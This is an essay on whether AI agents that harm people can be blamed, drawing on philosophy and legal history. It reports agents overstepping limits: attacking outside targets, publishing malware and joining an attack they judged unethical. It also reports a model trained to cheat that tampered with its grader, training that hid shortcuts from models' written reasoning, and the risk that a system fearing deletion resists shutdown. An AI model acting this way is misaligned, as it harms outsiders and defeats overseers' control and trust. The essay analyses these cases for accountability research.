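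The same criticism only partly applies to the incidents of 2026. People did tell those models to hack, and the exercises rewarded persistence. But nobody told Mythos 5 to publish malware in a public library or gave OpenAI's agents a plan for attacking Hugging Face, and in both cases the targets had no part in the test.

### A drive, recklessness, a misreading or a role

A developer who wants to prevent another incident cares why the model copied an outsider's database, though the outsider may not. If the model misread an instruction, a clearer prompt can fix the problem, but it may do little about a tendency to ignore risk.

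A misreading explains part of what Opus 4.7 did. It had not been told its limits clearly, and it attacked much less often when it learned that it lacked permission. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because a model can follow the first instruction even if someone has left a connection open. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face understood that they were going beyond their task, so clearer wording alone would probably not have stopped them.

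Role-playing is harder to rule out. Mythos 5 wrote like a contestant in an elaborate game, and many of its training tasks took place in simulations, which may have taught it to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure. The replication can't settle this, because the model was right that it was in a simulation. Tests with fake victims can't show what a model would do to people it believed were real, and it would be unethical to use real ones. In the original incident, the role at least had limits, since a flat statement that the system was live stopped the model from continuing by the same route, but anything less explicit left outsiders exposed to what the model treated as a game.

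Recklessness fits the widest range of results. It accounts for a model that acknowledges a risk and continues, and for agents that identify an action as unethical and join in. It also fits a test in which Anthropic gave the internal model permission to end a broken task without penalty, which worked better when given earlier. In runs that started from the point where its target had disappeared, the model always gave up within four turns. In runs that started later, when it was already questioning whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

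That result is also evidence against a drive, at least one for survival or power. So is the behaviour of the early version of Opus 4.6, which tried to abandon its task eight times and failed because the command for doing so didn't work. An agent with a strong drive to attack would have had no reason to try to stop. The evidence is not conclusive, partly because it depends on what the models wrote. Google's accidental penalty had shown that training can remove shortcuts from a model's reasoning without removing them from its behaviour, and Anthropic disclosed that it had mistakenly scored written reasoning in a fraction of its own training runs. Anthropic did not link those runs to the incidents.

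A drive to finish tasks or score well is harder to rule out than a drive to survive, because in a single exercise a model with such a drive would behave much like one that is merely persistent. One way to tell them apart is to change the task and see whether the model still pursues high scores. Anthropic did something close to this when it deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that rewarded cheating. In later tests, that model tampered with the program that scored it, gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and attacked simulated companies. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, it attacked in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. The model kept pursuing high scores from one task to another without being told to, which is close to what this debate means by a drive, whether or not the model felt anything.

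## Is harm from such a system like a flood, an animal, a product or a company?

Floods and diseases have no feelings or desires, yet they have always killed people. An AI agent that attacks a stranger's computer without feeling anything is similar in that respect. Philosophers traditionally call the harm done by floods and diseases natural evil and contrast it with moral evil, such as war and torture, which people commit. "Evil" here means any severe and unnecessary harm, whether or not anyone was wicked.

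*Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics* (Floridi and Sanders, 2001) defines natural evil as harm that people do not start and cannot prevent or control. Once people gain the power to prevent a harm, it is no longer a natural evil. Smallpox was a natural evil for most of history, but a death from it now would be a moral evil. Floridi and Sanders think most of the ten plagues of Egypt would count as human negligence today.

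They then add a third class, artificial evil, for harm that comes from things people have made. Some of these things, such as traffic and pollution, have no control over what they do. Others, such as robots and computer viruses, are autonomous, meaning they sense their surroundings and pursue goals without anyone's direct intervention. One example of artificial evil is a hospital monitor that restarts during an operation because its software clashes with other programs.

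Floridi and Sanders conclude that some harm done by software is nobody's fault. An obvious objection is that people made the software, so the harm it does is still moral evil. Floridi and Sanders accept this objection for pollution, but not for autonomous programs. They compare the maker of such a program to a parent, who is not normally to blame for what a child does, and the program to a pet, which can do harm but cannot deserve blame.

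The comparisons with children and pets don't fit together well, because parents become less responsible as a child grows into someone who can take the blame, whereas a pet never can, so people hold its owner responsible. The smallpox example also supports the opposite conclusion. If being able to prevent a disease makes deaths from it a moral evil, being able to test and restrict software should do the same for the harm it causes. "Artificial evil" is a useful name for where a harm comes from, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for it.

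### Six comparisons

People often compare AI to older causes of harm. The table asks the same questions about each of them and about an AI agent.

| | Did someone make it? | Does it adapt to what people do against it? | Does it respond to instructions? | Could people foresee the harm? | Who has answered for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | Only if people stored or moved the water | No | No | Often | Nobody, or whoever stored the water |
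| Virus | Usually not | Yes, through mutation and selection | No | In general, but not each new variant | Usually nobody |
| Evolution | No | Yes, over generations | No | In broad outline | Nobody |
| Dangerous animal | People breed or keep it | Yes, it learns | A few commands | Yes, if it is known to be fierce | At first the animal, later its owner |
| Defective product | Yes | No | Only through its controls | Often, by testing | Usually the maker or seller |
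| Corporation | Yes | Yes | Yes, though it may look for loopholes | Often | The company, sometimes its managers |
| AI agent | Yes | Yes, even within one task | Usually | In kind more than in detail | Disputed |

### Floods, viruses and evolution

Whether anyone is responsible for a flood depends on how the water got there. In the 1860s, the owners of an English mill hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir. The water broke through old, soil-filled mine shafts beneath it and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The engineer and the contractor had noticed the shafts but failed to take proper care. Although the mill owners knew nothing about the problem, the House of Lords made them pay in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). The judges held that anyone who collects something on their land that is likely to cause harm if it escapes, whether "beasts, or water, or filth, or stenches", must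 keep it in at their own risk.

One of the judges, Lord Cranworth, compared two earlier cases about neighbouring mines. In one, water drained naturally from a higher mine into a lower one, and the owner of the higher mine owed nothing. In the other, the owner pumped up extra water, which ran into the neighbour's mine, and he had to pay although he had not been negligent. Water has no drives, but the second owner was liable because he had moved it. This kind of liability doesn't require moral fault, so it doesn't show that the mill owners deserved blame.

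Like the mill owners, an AI developer has built up something that was not there before. But water doesn't adapt to repairs, so once engineers have sealed the shafts properly, they can expect the reservoir to hold.

A virus does respond to precautions, in a sense. If a vaccine stops most variants, any variant that happens to escape it will spread, even though the virus has no goal of evading it. This is evolution by natural selection, and it is the closest comparison for training an AI system, which also selects whatever scores well. Nobody is responsible for evolution itself, but a farmer who overuses antibiotics helps to breed resistant bacteria and could be held responsible for that.

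The comparison with evolution is misleading for finished systems, because some of them, unlike evolution, can take a loss now for a gain later. A chess program can give up its queen to win ten moves later, but a harmful mutation usually dies out even if it would have become useful in combination with another one.

### Animals and their owners

An animal is more like an AI agent than a flood is, because animals sense their surroundings, learn and act to bring about particular outcomes. For much of history, people harmed by an animal took action against the animal itself. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes traced this change in *Early Forms of Liability*, the first lecture in *The Common Law* (1881), which follows how liability moved away from the animal.

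Under the law in the Book of Exodus, an ox that kills someone must be stoned, but its owner goes free unless he had been warned that it was dangerous. Plato's *Laws* proposes that an animal that kills someone be put to death and thrown over the border. In Athens, stones and pieces of iron that had killed someone were also thrown over the border. Under Rome's Twelve Tables of 451 BC, the owner of an animal that did damage had to hand it over or pay.

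Holmes thought Roman liability for harm done by animals was still directed at the animal itself. Victims sued whoever owned it at the time of the lawsuit, even if someone else had been in charge of it when it did the damage. If a wild animal escaped, its keeper was no longer liable because he no longer owned it, which excused people in the most dangerous cases. Roman law only later made owners pay for failing to restrain a dog. By Holmes's time, the owner of an animal known to be fierce had to pay even if it escaped through no negligence. Lawyers justified this by saying it was careless to keep such an animal at all. Holmes believed the older rules began in a desire for revenge, the same impulse that makes a civilised man kick a door when it pinches his finger, and that lawyers found better reasons for them later.

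The later approach suits AI better because deleting one copy of a program leaves the others running, whereas killing an ox stops it from goring again. But the comparison with animals is misleading in two ways. A farmer knows what bulls do and can build a suitable fence, while developers keep discovering what their systems can do. AI systems can also follow written instructions, which bulls can't. In Anthropic's experiments, Opus 4.7 stopped accessing the real company altogether when a note from the operator prohibited it. Operators therefore have less excuse for harm that such an instruction could have prevented.

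### The deodand

For roughly 750 years, England had a rule that targeted the animal or object that caused an accidental death, according to Hockstad's *Religious Reformation and the Law of Unnatural Death in England*. The animal or object became a deodand, from the Latin for "to be given to God". A coroner's jury identified the deodand and set its value, and the owner had to surrender it or pay that amount. The money went to the Crown, or to a local lord or bishop who held the right to it, and was supposed to be spent on good causes.

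The main test was whether the thing had been moving. Lord Campbell explained the rule in 1845, according to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament. If a man fell while climbing the wheel of a stationary wagon, the Crown took only the wheel, but if the wagon was moving, the Crown took the wagon, the horses and the load.

Juries often adjusted their findings to spare the owner. Butler (2020), in *Carts, Ships, and Trains*, describes a 1386 inquest into the death of a ten-year-old boy who had an epileptic seizure, fell from a ship and hit his head on rocks. The jurors could have taken the ship, but they blamed the rocks, which they valued at fourpence. Officials could also be greedy. When a servant drowned in 1313 with £50 of his master's money sewn into his shirt, the bishop of Ely's men declared the money a deodand, and the bishop kept it until the king told him to give it back. Butler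 doubts that the coins drowned the man, but a reader pointed out that £50 in silver would have weighed about 50 pounds.

Historians disagree about what the rule was originally for. Campbell said the money had paid for masses for the dead person's soul. He also said the rule was not meant to punish owners, since the Crown would take an owner's sword even if a stranger had borrowed it without permission and used it to kill someone. Kirton-Darling, in *Searching for pigeons in the belfry*, finds that deodands sometimes supported bereaved families. After the stuntman Robert Cocking died in 1837 because his parachute did not open, the Treasury gave the parachute to a fund for his widow.

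By then, juries were using the rule to punish negligence, above all by railway companies. On Christmas Eve 1841 a train ran into a landslide at Sonning. The company had put the third-class passengers close to the engine, and the heavy goods behind crushed their coaches. Nine people died, and the jury set a deodand of £1,000. Another jury had set one of £2,000. But judges struck down many of the large awards on technical grounds, and families had no right to sue over a death, even though a man could claim compensation if a railway company's negligence broke his leg. Campbell complained about this in 1846, according to Hansard.

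Parliament changed both rules that August. UK Parliament's *Deodands abolition* ended the forfeitures from 1 September, and a second Act let families sue. Campbell had introduced the two bills together because he thought the fear of paying made railway directors more careful, and he would not remove one threat without replacing it. Butler attributes the abolition largely to pressure from the railways. The exchange favoured them because families now had to prove negligence and financial loss in a civil court, which few poor families could afford.

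A deodand did not require anyone to be at fault, and it did not treat the object as a criminal. Kirton-Darling points out that courts on the Continent put animals on trial, whereas an English jury only had to explain a death. Under a similar rule for AI, someone would have to decide, as the jurors did, what counts as the thing to be given up. Giving up one copy of a model would cost a company about as little as giving up the rocks did in 1386, but giving up the model and every copy in use might ruin it.

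### Products

Modern law usually traces harm done by a thing back to a person. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) gives product liability and the strict liability of animal owners as examples. Harm that can't be traced to anyone is called an "act of god". Alexander, Simon and Pinard, who wrote the paper, think AI agents may be hard to fit into this scheme, because the scheme works best when people control a thing and can predict what it will do.

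An AI system is like a product in one important way, because somebody designed it, sold it and could have tested it first. The comparison works well for the hospital software that used cost as a measure of illness, because the flaw was in the design and a better design removed most of it. It works less well for agents, whose behaviour depends on the task, their permissions and what they encounter. Unlike an ordinary faulty product, an agent may look for another way to continue when somebody tries to stop it. Its defect can be a tendency to carry on despite warnings, which Anthropic found in Mythos 5 only by replaying the incident with altered evidence.

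### Companies

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks that people who fear AI are really describing companies. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, starts with an example of Elon Musk's, in which an AI with the task of picking strawberries covers the whole Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang's argument runs as follows:

1. Such an AI would be brilliant but would lack insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what it is doing is a good idea.
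2. Companies already behave like this. The people in charge presumably have insight, but the market doesn't reward them for using it.
3. Technology billionaires expect a superintelligent AI to stop at nothing because that is how they run their own businesses.
4. Their fears are probably sincere, but they reflect Silicon Valley and not necessarily a real threat.

Melanie Mitchell repeated the argument to Quanta Magazine, saying that people model their "AI fantasies" on big corporations.

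Step 3 is about where the fear comes from, which has no bearing on whether it is justified. A burglar may worry about burglary more than most people do and still be right to lock his door. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander also disputes the history in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), noting that Bostrom and others developed the theory before Silicon Valley took it up.

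Step 2 supports the fear of AI. Alexander classes evolution, companies and future AI together as optimisers that aren't human. Facebook is made up of people who know that people value time with their friends offline, so in a sense it knows this too, but it has no incentive to act on the knowledge. Alexander writes that concluding AI is safe because it resembles companies is like concluding that nobody will ever build a fusion power plant because stars already run on fusion. If companies do serious harm in pursuit of profit, they are evidence that something can pursue a goal and do damage without feeling anything itself.

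Chiang's essay is more persuasive about priorities. He worried more about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about superintelligence, which was reasonable in 2017. The two worries now overlap, because large companies build the most capable AI and decide what to train it for. Insight may also be less of a safeguard than Chiang hoped, since many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was unethical and joined in anyway.

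The main difference between companies and AI agents is that companies are made of people. An employee can refuse an order, resign or talk to a newspaper, and a court can send a director to prison. A company also has its own money to compensate its victims, and the law treats it as a person for that purpose. An AI agent has only the money people let it use.

### A cause that plans

Floods and smallpox have killed enormous numbers of people, so something can be extremely dangerous without having wants or even goals. But floods, viruses, faulty products and evolution cannot plan. Animals plan only a little, and companies plan because the people in them do. Planning means doing something that is useless in itself because it makes something else possible, as when Mythos 5 looked for a phone number to register an email address.

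A set of safeguards can give much less protection against an agent that plans than against accidents. Suppose something can escape only if three safeguards fail, and each fails by accident on one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, all three will fail on the same day about once in a million days. But an agent that is looking for a way out and has an even chance of defeating each safeguard will get through all three on one attempt in eight. A calculation of the risk from accidents therefore doesn't cover the risk from such an agent.

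It also changes what people can be expected to foresee. The mill owners' engineer could have listed the shafts under the reservoir, but an operator can't list every route a capable agent might find. The operator can still foresee that an agent with a difficult task may look for such a route, especially after the incidents of 2026. Under the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*, the mill owners had to pay even though they hadn't foreseen the route the water took.

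## Can a system that wants nothing be blamed?

A court can make mill owners pay for a flood without deciding that they did anything wrong. Blame has stricter conditions. The philosopher Christian List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three:

- Control: the agent was able to choose between its options.
- Knowledge: it had the information it needed to judge those options, or could reasonably have got it.
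- Moral agency: it can judge what is right and wrong, and can act on those judgements.

Control doesn't seem to require a felt want. Suppose again that an AI agent deletes a company's only backups to cut the storage bill. We don't blame a man for breaking a window if somebody pushed him into it, but the agent had other ways to save money. Carissa Véliz argues in *Moral zombies* that algorithms could not have acted otherwise, given their design and input. This isn't literally true of language models, which usually choose their words partly at random. In a hacking exercise, for instance, Anthropic's internal model sometimes backed off and sometimes carried on from the same moment. But randomness isn't control, since a die could also have landed differently. Control means choosing an option because of what it leads to, and a chess program does that without feeling anything.

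Knowledge of ordinary facts doesn't require feelings either. A list of the company's files could show the agent that no other copies existed. It's less clear whether a system without feelings can understand what losing ten years of work means to somebody, and this matters for the third condition. Someone who responds to moral reasons will sometimes stop because an action would hurt another person. Philosophers disagree about whether a system can do that if nothing matters to it.

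### Testing for agency without looking for feelings

Under Dennett's intentional stance, something is an agent if treating it as one predicts its behaviour well, whether or not it has feelings. List treats successful prediction only as evidence of agency. For List, a real agent has an internal record of how things are, a goal for how they should be, and the ability to act on both. A person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and goes to get it meets these conditions, and a robot could too.

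Judging whether something is an agent by its behaviour alone can lead to mistakes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock behaves like something trying to stop the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. The paper therefore proposes a causal test, under which an agent is a system that would follow a different policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects.

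In their main example, a mouse stands on ice in the middle of three squares. It can head left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Heading right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and heading left gets it with probability 0.30. If researchers usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start heading left. It will also head left if they leave the cheese alone but make the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three-quarters of the time.

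The test can also separate the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. Suppose the researchers give the mouse cheese wherever it ends up. If it then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

The same test works on machines. Suppose an engineer changes a heater so that it cools the room. A thermostat set to 20°C will switch it on when the room is at 16°C and leave it on as the temperature falls. If a developer trained a neural network to control the heater by rewarding it for comfortable temperatures, then froze its weights, the network will usually make the same mistake, because it learned its policy when the heater produced heat.

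| System | What happens once the heater cools the room | An agent by the causal test? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat on the wall | It keeps the heater on in a cold room | No |
| Thermostat together with its designers | Designers who knew about the change would have wired it the other way | Yes |
| Trained controller with frozen weights | It keeps following the policy it learned | Generally not |
| Controller together with its training | Further training teaches it to switch the heater off in a cold room | Yes |

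A language-model agent also has frozen weights, but it could read the temperature log, detect that the heater was making things worse and turn it off. Whether this is a new policy or the old policy responding to new information, the agent has changed what it does because the effects of its actions have changed, and that is the part of control that matters for blame.

Passing the test is not enough for blame, since a mouse passes it and nobody should blame a mouse. But when a simple system does harm, the test suggests looking at the process that created it. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such systems often get much of their goal-directedness from that process. The frozen controller aimed at a temperature only because a developer had rewarded it for doing so.

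### Accountable without being responsible

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that a system can be a moral agent without feelings, free will or any other mental states. It has to meet three criteria:

- Interactivity: it responds to its surroundings by changing its state.
- Autonomy: it can also change its state without an outside stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

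If such a system can do good or evil, they count it as a moral agent. *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, Floridi's later version of the argument, describes a hypothetical recording of two carers in a hospital. Both respond to their patients, make their own decisions and revise their methods as they learn. One kills a patient and the other cures a patient. One carer is a machine, but the recording does not show which. Floridi concludes that if the human's action counts as morally good or evil, so does the machine's.

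Floridi and Sanders distinguish accountability, which means being the source of some good or evil, from responsibility, which also requires the right state of mind. Oedipus was accountable for killing his father but not responsible, because he had tried to avoid it. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a buried child is also accountable but not responsible, because the search is a game to the dog.

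Véliz objects that morality is about evaluating what agents do, so identifying a moral agent that nobody can praise or blame is pointless. Part of this dispute is about words, since "accountable" here means little more than that a system that can adapt caused something good or bad. Floridi accepts that blaming a program would be ridiculous, so both sides agree that the agent that deleted the backups can't be blamed.

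The criteria also make a machine's adaptability depend on what the observer can see. Floridi illustrates this with a machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes to learn noughts and crosses. Each of about 300 boxes stands for a position and contains coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose a move. After a loss, the operator removes the beads that led to it, and after a draw or a win adds more of the same colours. Eventually the machine stops losing. Someone who watches only the games would consider the machine adaptable because its way of playing changes, but someone who also sees the boxes and the instructions would not, because the rule for moving beads stays the same.

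Floridi accepts both descriptions and thinks the first suits commercial software, because its users can't read the code. But then a company could make its program a moral agent by keeping the code secret and undo this by publishing it, which is an odd basis for deciding who is accountable. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) replies to Floridi and Sanders by comparing the user's view of a program with the designer's. If nothing can modify the table that controls a program's behaviour, the designer bears full responsibility, however independent the program looks to its users.

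Floridi and Sanders also propose sanctions for programs that do harm, modelled on those for people. Monitoring and modification would replace social disapproval, disconnection from the network would replace prison, and deletion by the program's owners, with no copy kept, would replace execution. Anti-virus software already offers similar choices for an infected file.

### Moral zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but feels nothing. Véliz thinks that algorithms are something like moral zombies, able to help and harm people but not to be moral agents. The argument is roughly this:

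1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. A consideration is a moral reason for someone only if they care about it.
3. A being that feels nothing cares about nothing. Its "values" are items on a list, perhaps with a number for how much each one counts.
4. There is not enough evidence to think that algorithms feel anything.
5. We should therefore not regard them as moral agents, or blame them.

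Suppose you tell a zombie that it's hurting you by standing on your foot, and it steps back. Véliz doubts that it has responded to your reason, since it has no idea what pain is. Similarly, if a robot carries a tired person's shopping, the person's tiredness is an instruction to the robot rather than a reason. Véliz thinks you need to have felt something to respond to such reasons, though you don't need to have felt every pain, since people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

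*Moral zombies* also says that people cannot persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only program it one way or another. That fairly described most software in 2021, but people now change what language models do by explaining things to them. GPT-4o gave sensible moral reasons for refusing to give people tumours. But a model can learn to write such reasons without acting on them, so what it does is better evidence than the reasons it gives.

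The causal test suggests that researchers could collect that evidence by changing only whether an action would hurt anyone and seeing whether the system acts differently. Anthropic's experiments with Mythos 5 came close to this. The model responded much more readily to a fresh reminder of its limits than to signs that its targets were real. But a flat statement that the system was live did make it act differently, so it was at least slightly sensitive to harm.

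We might call a person callous for behaving like this, and blame them for it. Blame would be appropriate because we assume the person could have cared. Whether the same assumption makes sense for Mythos 5 depends on step 2 or step 3 of Véliz's argument, and behavioural experiments can't settle either step. Someone who rejects step 2 will say that a system responds to a moral reason if the reason reliably changes what it does. Human cases don't help much, because everyone we know to have responded to moral reasons has also had feelings.

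Véliz points to psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent but lack guilt and sympathy. They are good evidence that intelligence doesn't guarantee moral understanding. But psychopaths feel pleasure and pain, so they are poor evidence that moral understanding requires the capacity to feel. They lack concern for other people, and it's an open question whether something that feels nothing could have that concern, or have something else that serves the same purpose.

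Véliz also worries that blaming algorithms would let the people who design, commission and supervise them escape blame. This is a serious risk, and a good reason for a court to be suspicious of a company that blames its software. But the risk doesn't show that blaming an algorithm would be mistaken, and blaming one party needn't excuse another. If a bank clerk steals from customers, a manager who ignored their complaints is still at fault.

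### Companies and conversations

People blame companies even though companies themselves feel nothing. List gives the example of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found terrible safety procedures throughout the company that ran it. If it makes sense to blame that company, List argues, a lack of feelings can't by itself rule out blaming an AI system. List also suggests that a company is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics.

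A company can meet the three conditions because it can discuss what it does. It may have an ethics committee or a compliance department, so outsiders can object to a plan on moral grounds, get an answer and sometimes change the plan. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls such an organisation "conversable". An animal has goals but is not conversable.

The obvious objection is that a company can respond to moral reasons only because its employees can. If someone on the ethics committee is horrified by a proposal, the company's response depends on that person's feelings. List replies that what matters is whether the organisation as a whole responds, not how it does so. This is a reasonable view of responsibility, but it makes companies weaker evidence about AI, because they show only that something without feelings of its own can be responsible when some of its parts have feelings.

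Gabriel Hallevy, whom Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) quote, argues that since criminal law already applies to companies, it would be unreasonable to exclude AI systems, which physically imitate human attributes much better than companies do. But companies aren't answerable because they look like people, and a mannequin isn't a better candidate for prosecution than a company just because it looks more human.

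List does not claim that present systems meet the conditions, and proposes that, in the meantime, regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take on full responsibility. Developers can try to make a system fit in two ways. They can write moral rules into it, which makes its behaviour easier to check, but nobody knows how to write down all of morality. Or they can train it on many examples of good judgement, which may capture more of what people care about but is harder to verify.

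Many agents joined the attack on Hugging Face although they recognised it as unethical, which is a reason for caution about the second method. Under List's condition, a system must be able to act on moral judgements as well as make them. A few agents refused to join, which suggests that such systems can sometimes act on their judgements, but a regulator would want to know how reliably they do so.

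### Giving a system legal standing without deciding whether it has a mind

Some writers think the law can avoid these questions. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately. A society could, for instance, make an AI system subject to sanctions without letting it vote or deciding whether it is conscious. They would base the decision on which obligations are useful to assign and whether the system has a stable identity, so that others can find it and hold it to those obligations.

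Leibo and colleagues' main example is an AI agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers, keeps running after its owner dies, and does some harm years later. They compare it to a ship. Under maritime law, a claimant who can't reach a ship's foreign owners can bring a case against the ship itself, and a court can seize and sell it to pay the claim. A court could similarly seize the agent's money or shut down its software. They also mention the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017 without any legal claim that it is conscious.

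Alexander and colleagues disagree that either example is a precedent for holding a thing responsible. When the United States brought a case against 422 casks of wine in 1828, nobody thought the wine was responsible for anything. The procedure let the court decide who should have the casks, regardless of who owned them. The legal person associated with a river is strictly an organisation connected to a group of people, not the water. In their view, seizing the agent's money could still compensate its victims.

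In the abstract of a 2026 paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, Shruti Rajagopalan argues that for two thousand years the law has treated some nonhuman things as persons, including Roman corporate bodies, Hindu idols and Islamic charitable endowments. In each case the law has worked through human officeholders, whom courts can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent can act without any legal status, and sometimes no identifiable person holds the corresponding office. Declaring the agent a person would not by itself provide a representative, assets or a way to stop it.

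Rajagopalan proposes borrowing instead from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones and driverless cars. Agents would need registration, identification, verification, financial backing, lifetime records and a means of suspending them, so that responsibility can always be traced to a human. This would help with an agent that outlives its owner, provided someone had registered it and set money aside. It would help less with an agent that someone released anonymously to avoid the rules. Legal personhood has the same weakness, because a court has to find an agent's money before it can seize it.

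Gervais and Nay think in *The Phantom Agent* that much of the confusion comes from combining three questions. The status question is whether an AI system is a legal person, and they answer that it need not be. The attribution question is which person or company the law should connect with the system's conduct. The governance question is how to regulate such systems.

They argue that courts can settle attribution without finding a mind in the machine, because legal intent has never depended only on what somebody privately thought. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and behaviour had reasonably conveyed that he meant it. Similarly, if a company's purchasing agent orders a thousand chairs, the company can't escape the contract by proving that no employee wanted them, because its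 decision to use the agent to buy things supplies the intent.

This helps decide who has to pay for the chairs, but it doesn't make anyone blameworthy. A court can treat the order as intentional for contract purposes even if everyone involved regards it as an innocent mistake. Someone deciding whether the agent deserves blame would still have to answer Véliz's argument.

### Punishing, correcting and withdrawing

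Véliz describes punishing a robot as "mere staging", because locking up something that doesn't value freedom takes nothing from it. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* similarly argues that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel things like pride and shame. If punishment is meant to make wrongdoers suffer what they deserve, this objection rules out punishing a system that feels nothing.

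Deterrence is different, because a threat can work on a planner that isn't afraid. The risk of retaliation was enough to make the coffee robot leave people alone. But such a threat works only while the system has something to lose, which the robot no longer does once the coffee has arrived. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face agreed to end their own runs to help the others, so a threat of deletion would probably not have deterred them.

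Punishing one company can also deter others. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, whom Bhargava and Velasquez also quote, note that other companies take examples of corporate punishment "very seriously". Deleting an AI system would deter other systems only if the news reached them and affected their choices. It would deter the developers of those systems, who would certainly notice, especially if the deletion cost somebody a lot of money. A fine would also deter people, because they would usually bear the cost.

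Modifying, disconnecting or deleting a program can prevent further harm whether or not it feels anything. Floridi compares this kind of correction to building higher banks along a river, which isn't meant to punish the river. The sanctions that Floridi and Sanders propose therefore make better sense as repairs than as punishments. A low score in training is also a correction, although engineers call it a penalty. It works by changing the model's weights, and it can go wrong. For example, Google found that a penalty on shortcuts made a model mention fewer of them.

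The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes establishing who was at fault in the past from establishing what people ought to do in future. Punishment depends at least partly on past fault, but the case for correcting or withdrawing a system depends on what it is likely to do next. The apps that sent lorries down Hall Lane were blameless but still needed correcting. The company whose backups were deleted can take away its agent's permission to delete files before anyone has decided who was at fault.

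Developers could try to make punishment effective by building systems that fear loss. But a system that feared deletion would also have a reason to hide its mistakes and, like the coffee robot that needs to stay charged, to resist being switched off.

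## Can it happen that nobody is to blame?

If a machine does harm and can't deserve blame itself, people usually look for a person who does. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes there is no such person. With ordinary machines, responsibility goes to whoever had control. If someone burns down a house while using a candle in the normal way, that person is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias thought learning machines break this pattern:

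1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules as it gains experience, so its makers and operators can't predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. It is therefore unfair to blame them for some of what it does.
4. It makes no sense to blame the machine.
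5. For some harms, then, there is nobody to blame.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually reach the shortest average waiting time, but not what it will do on a given afternoon. The manufacturer can't remove such errors without removing the lift's ability to learn.

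The manufacturer can still predict failures statistically. If one journey in a million strands somebody and the company's lifts make 20 million journeys a year, it can expect about 20 stranded passengers a year. Matthias dismissed such figures because they are no guarantee against errors. But knowing roughly how many people a product will harm is relevant to blame, even if the company can't name them in advance.

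Step 2 also needs adjusting for language models, because their weights usually stay fixed while people use them. Their makers still can't tell from the weights what a model will do, and an agent reacts to whatever it finds during a task. Matthias made the point about weights for neural networks in general, so the argument still holds, but it now depends more on makers not knowing what training has produced than on the system learning after it is sold.

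### Weapons and the wish to punish

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, applied similar reasoning to war. An autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considers who could stand trial instead:

- The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose wrong targets. If it has learned from experience since then, blaming them is like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
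- The commanding officer would be responsible for an artillery shell that landed off target, because firing it means accepting that risk. But the more the aircraft really chooses its own targets, the less the officer controls the choice.
- The machine is a suitable target only if people can punish it, which Sparrow thinks requires suffering that others would find morally compelling.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. Respect for enemies requires at least that someone can answer for the decision to kill them, and their relatives are entitled to know who made that decision and why. Sometimes nobody is responsible for an accident, but an army shouldn't choose a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible for the deaths it causes.

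Sparrow's argument is weakest where it assumes that an agent's autonomy frees everyone else from blame. He admits in a note that this is oversimplified, since people can share responsibility for the circumstances in which someone else acts. An officer who puts a notoriously brutal unit in charge of prisoners is partly to blame for what the soldiers do, even though they make their own decisions.

John Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) is about everyday robots, and focuses more on what people will want after a robot causes harm than on what is right. Danaher separates compensation from retribution. If a robot car kills a pedestrian, an insurance fund can pay the family, but it can't provide a culpable person to punish. Danaher cites psychological evidence that people want wrongdoers to suffer in proportion to their guilt. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, people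 wanted bankers punished, and fines for banks did not satisfy them. As robots cause more harm, people will look for someone to punish and often find only a large team of engineers, each with a small share of blame at most.

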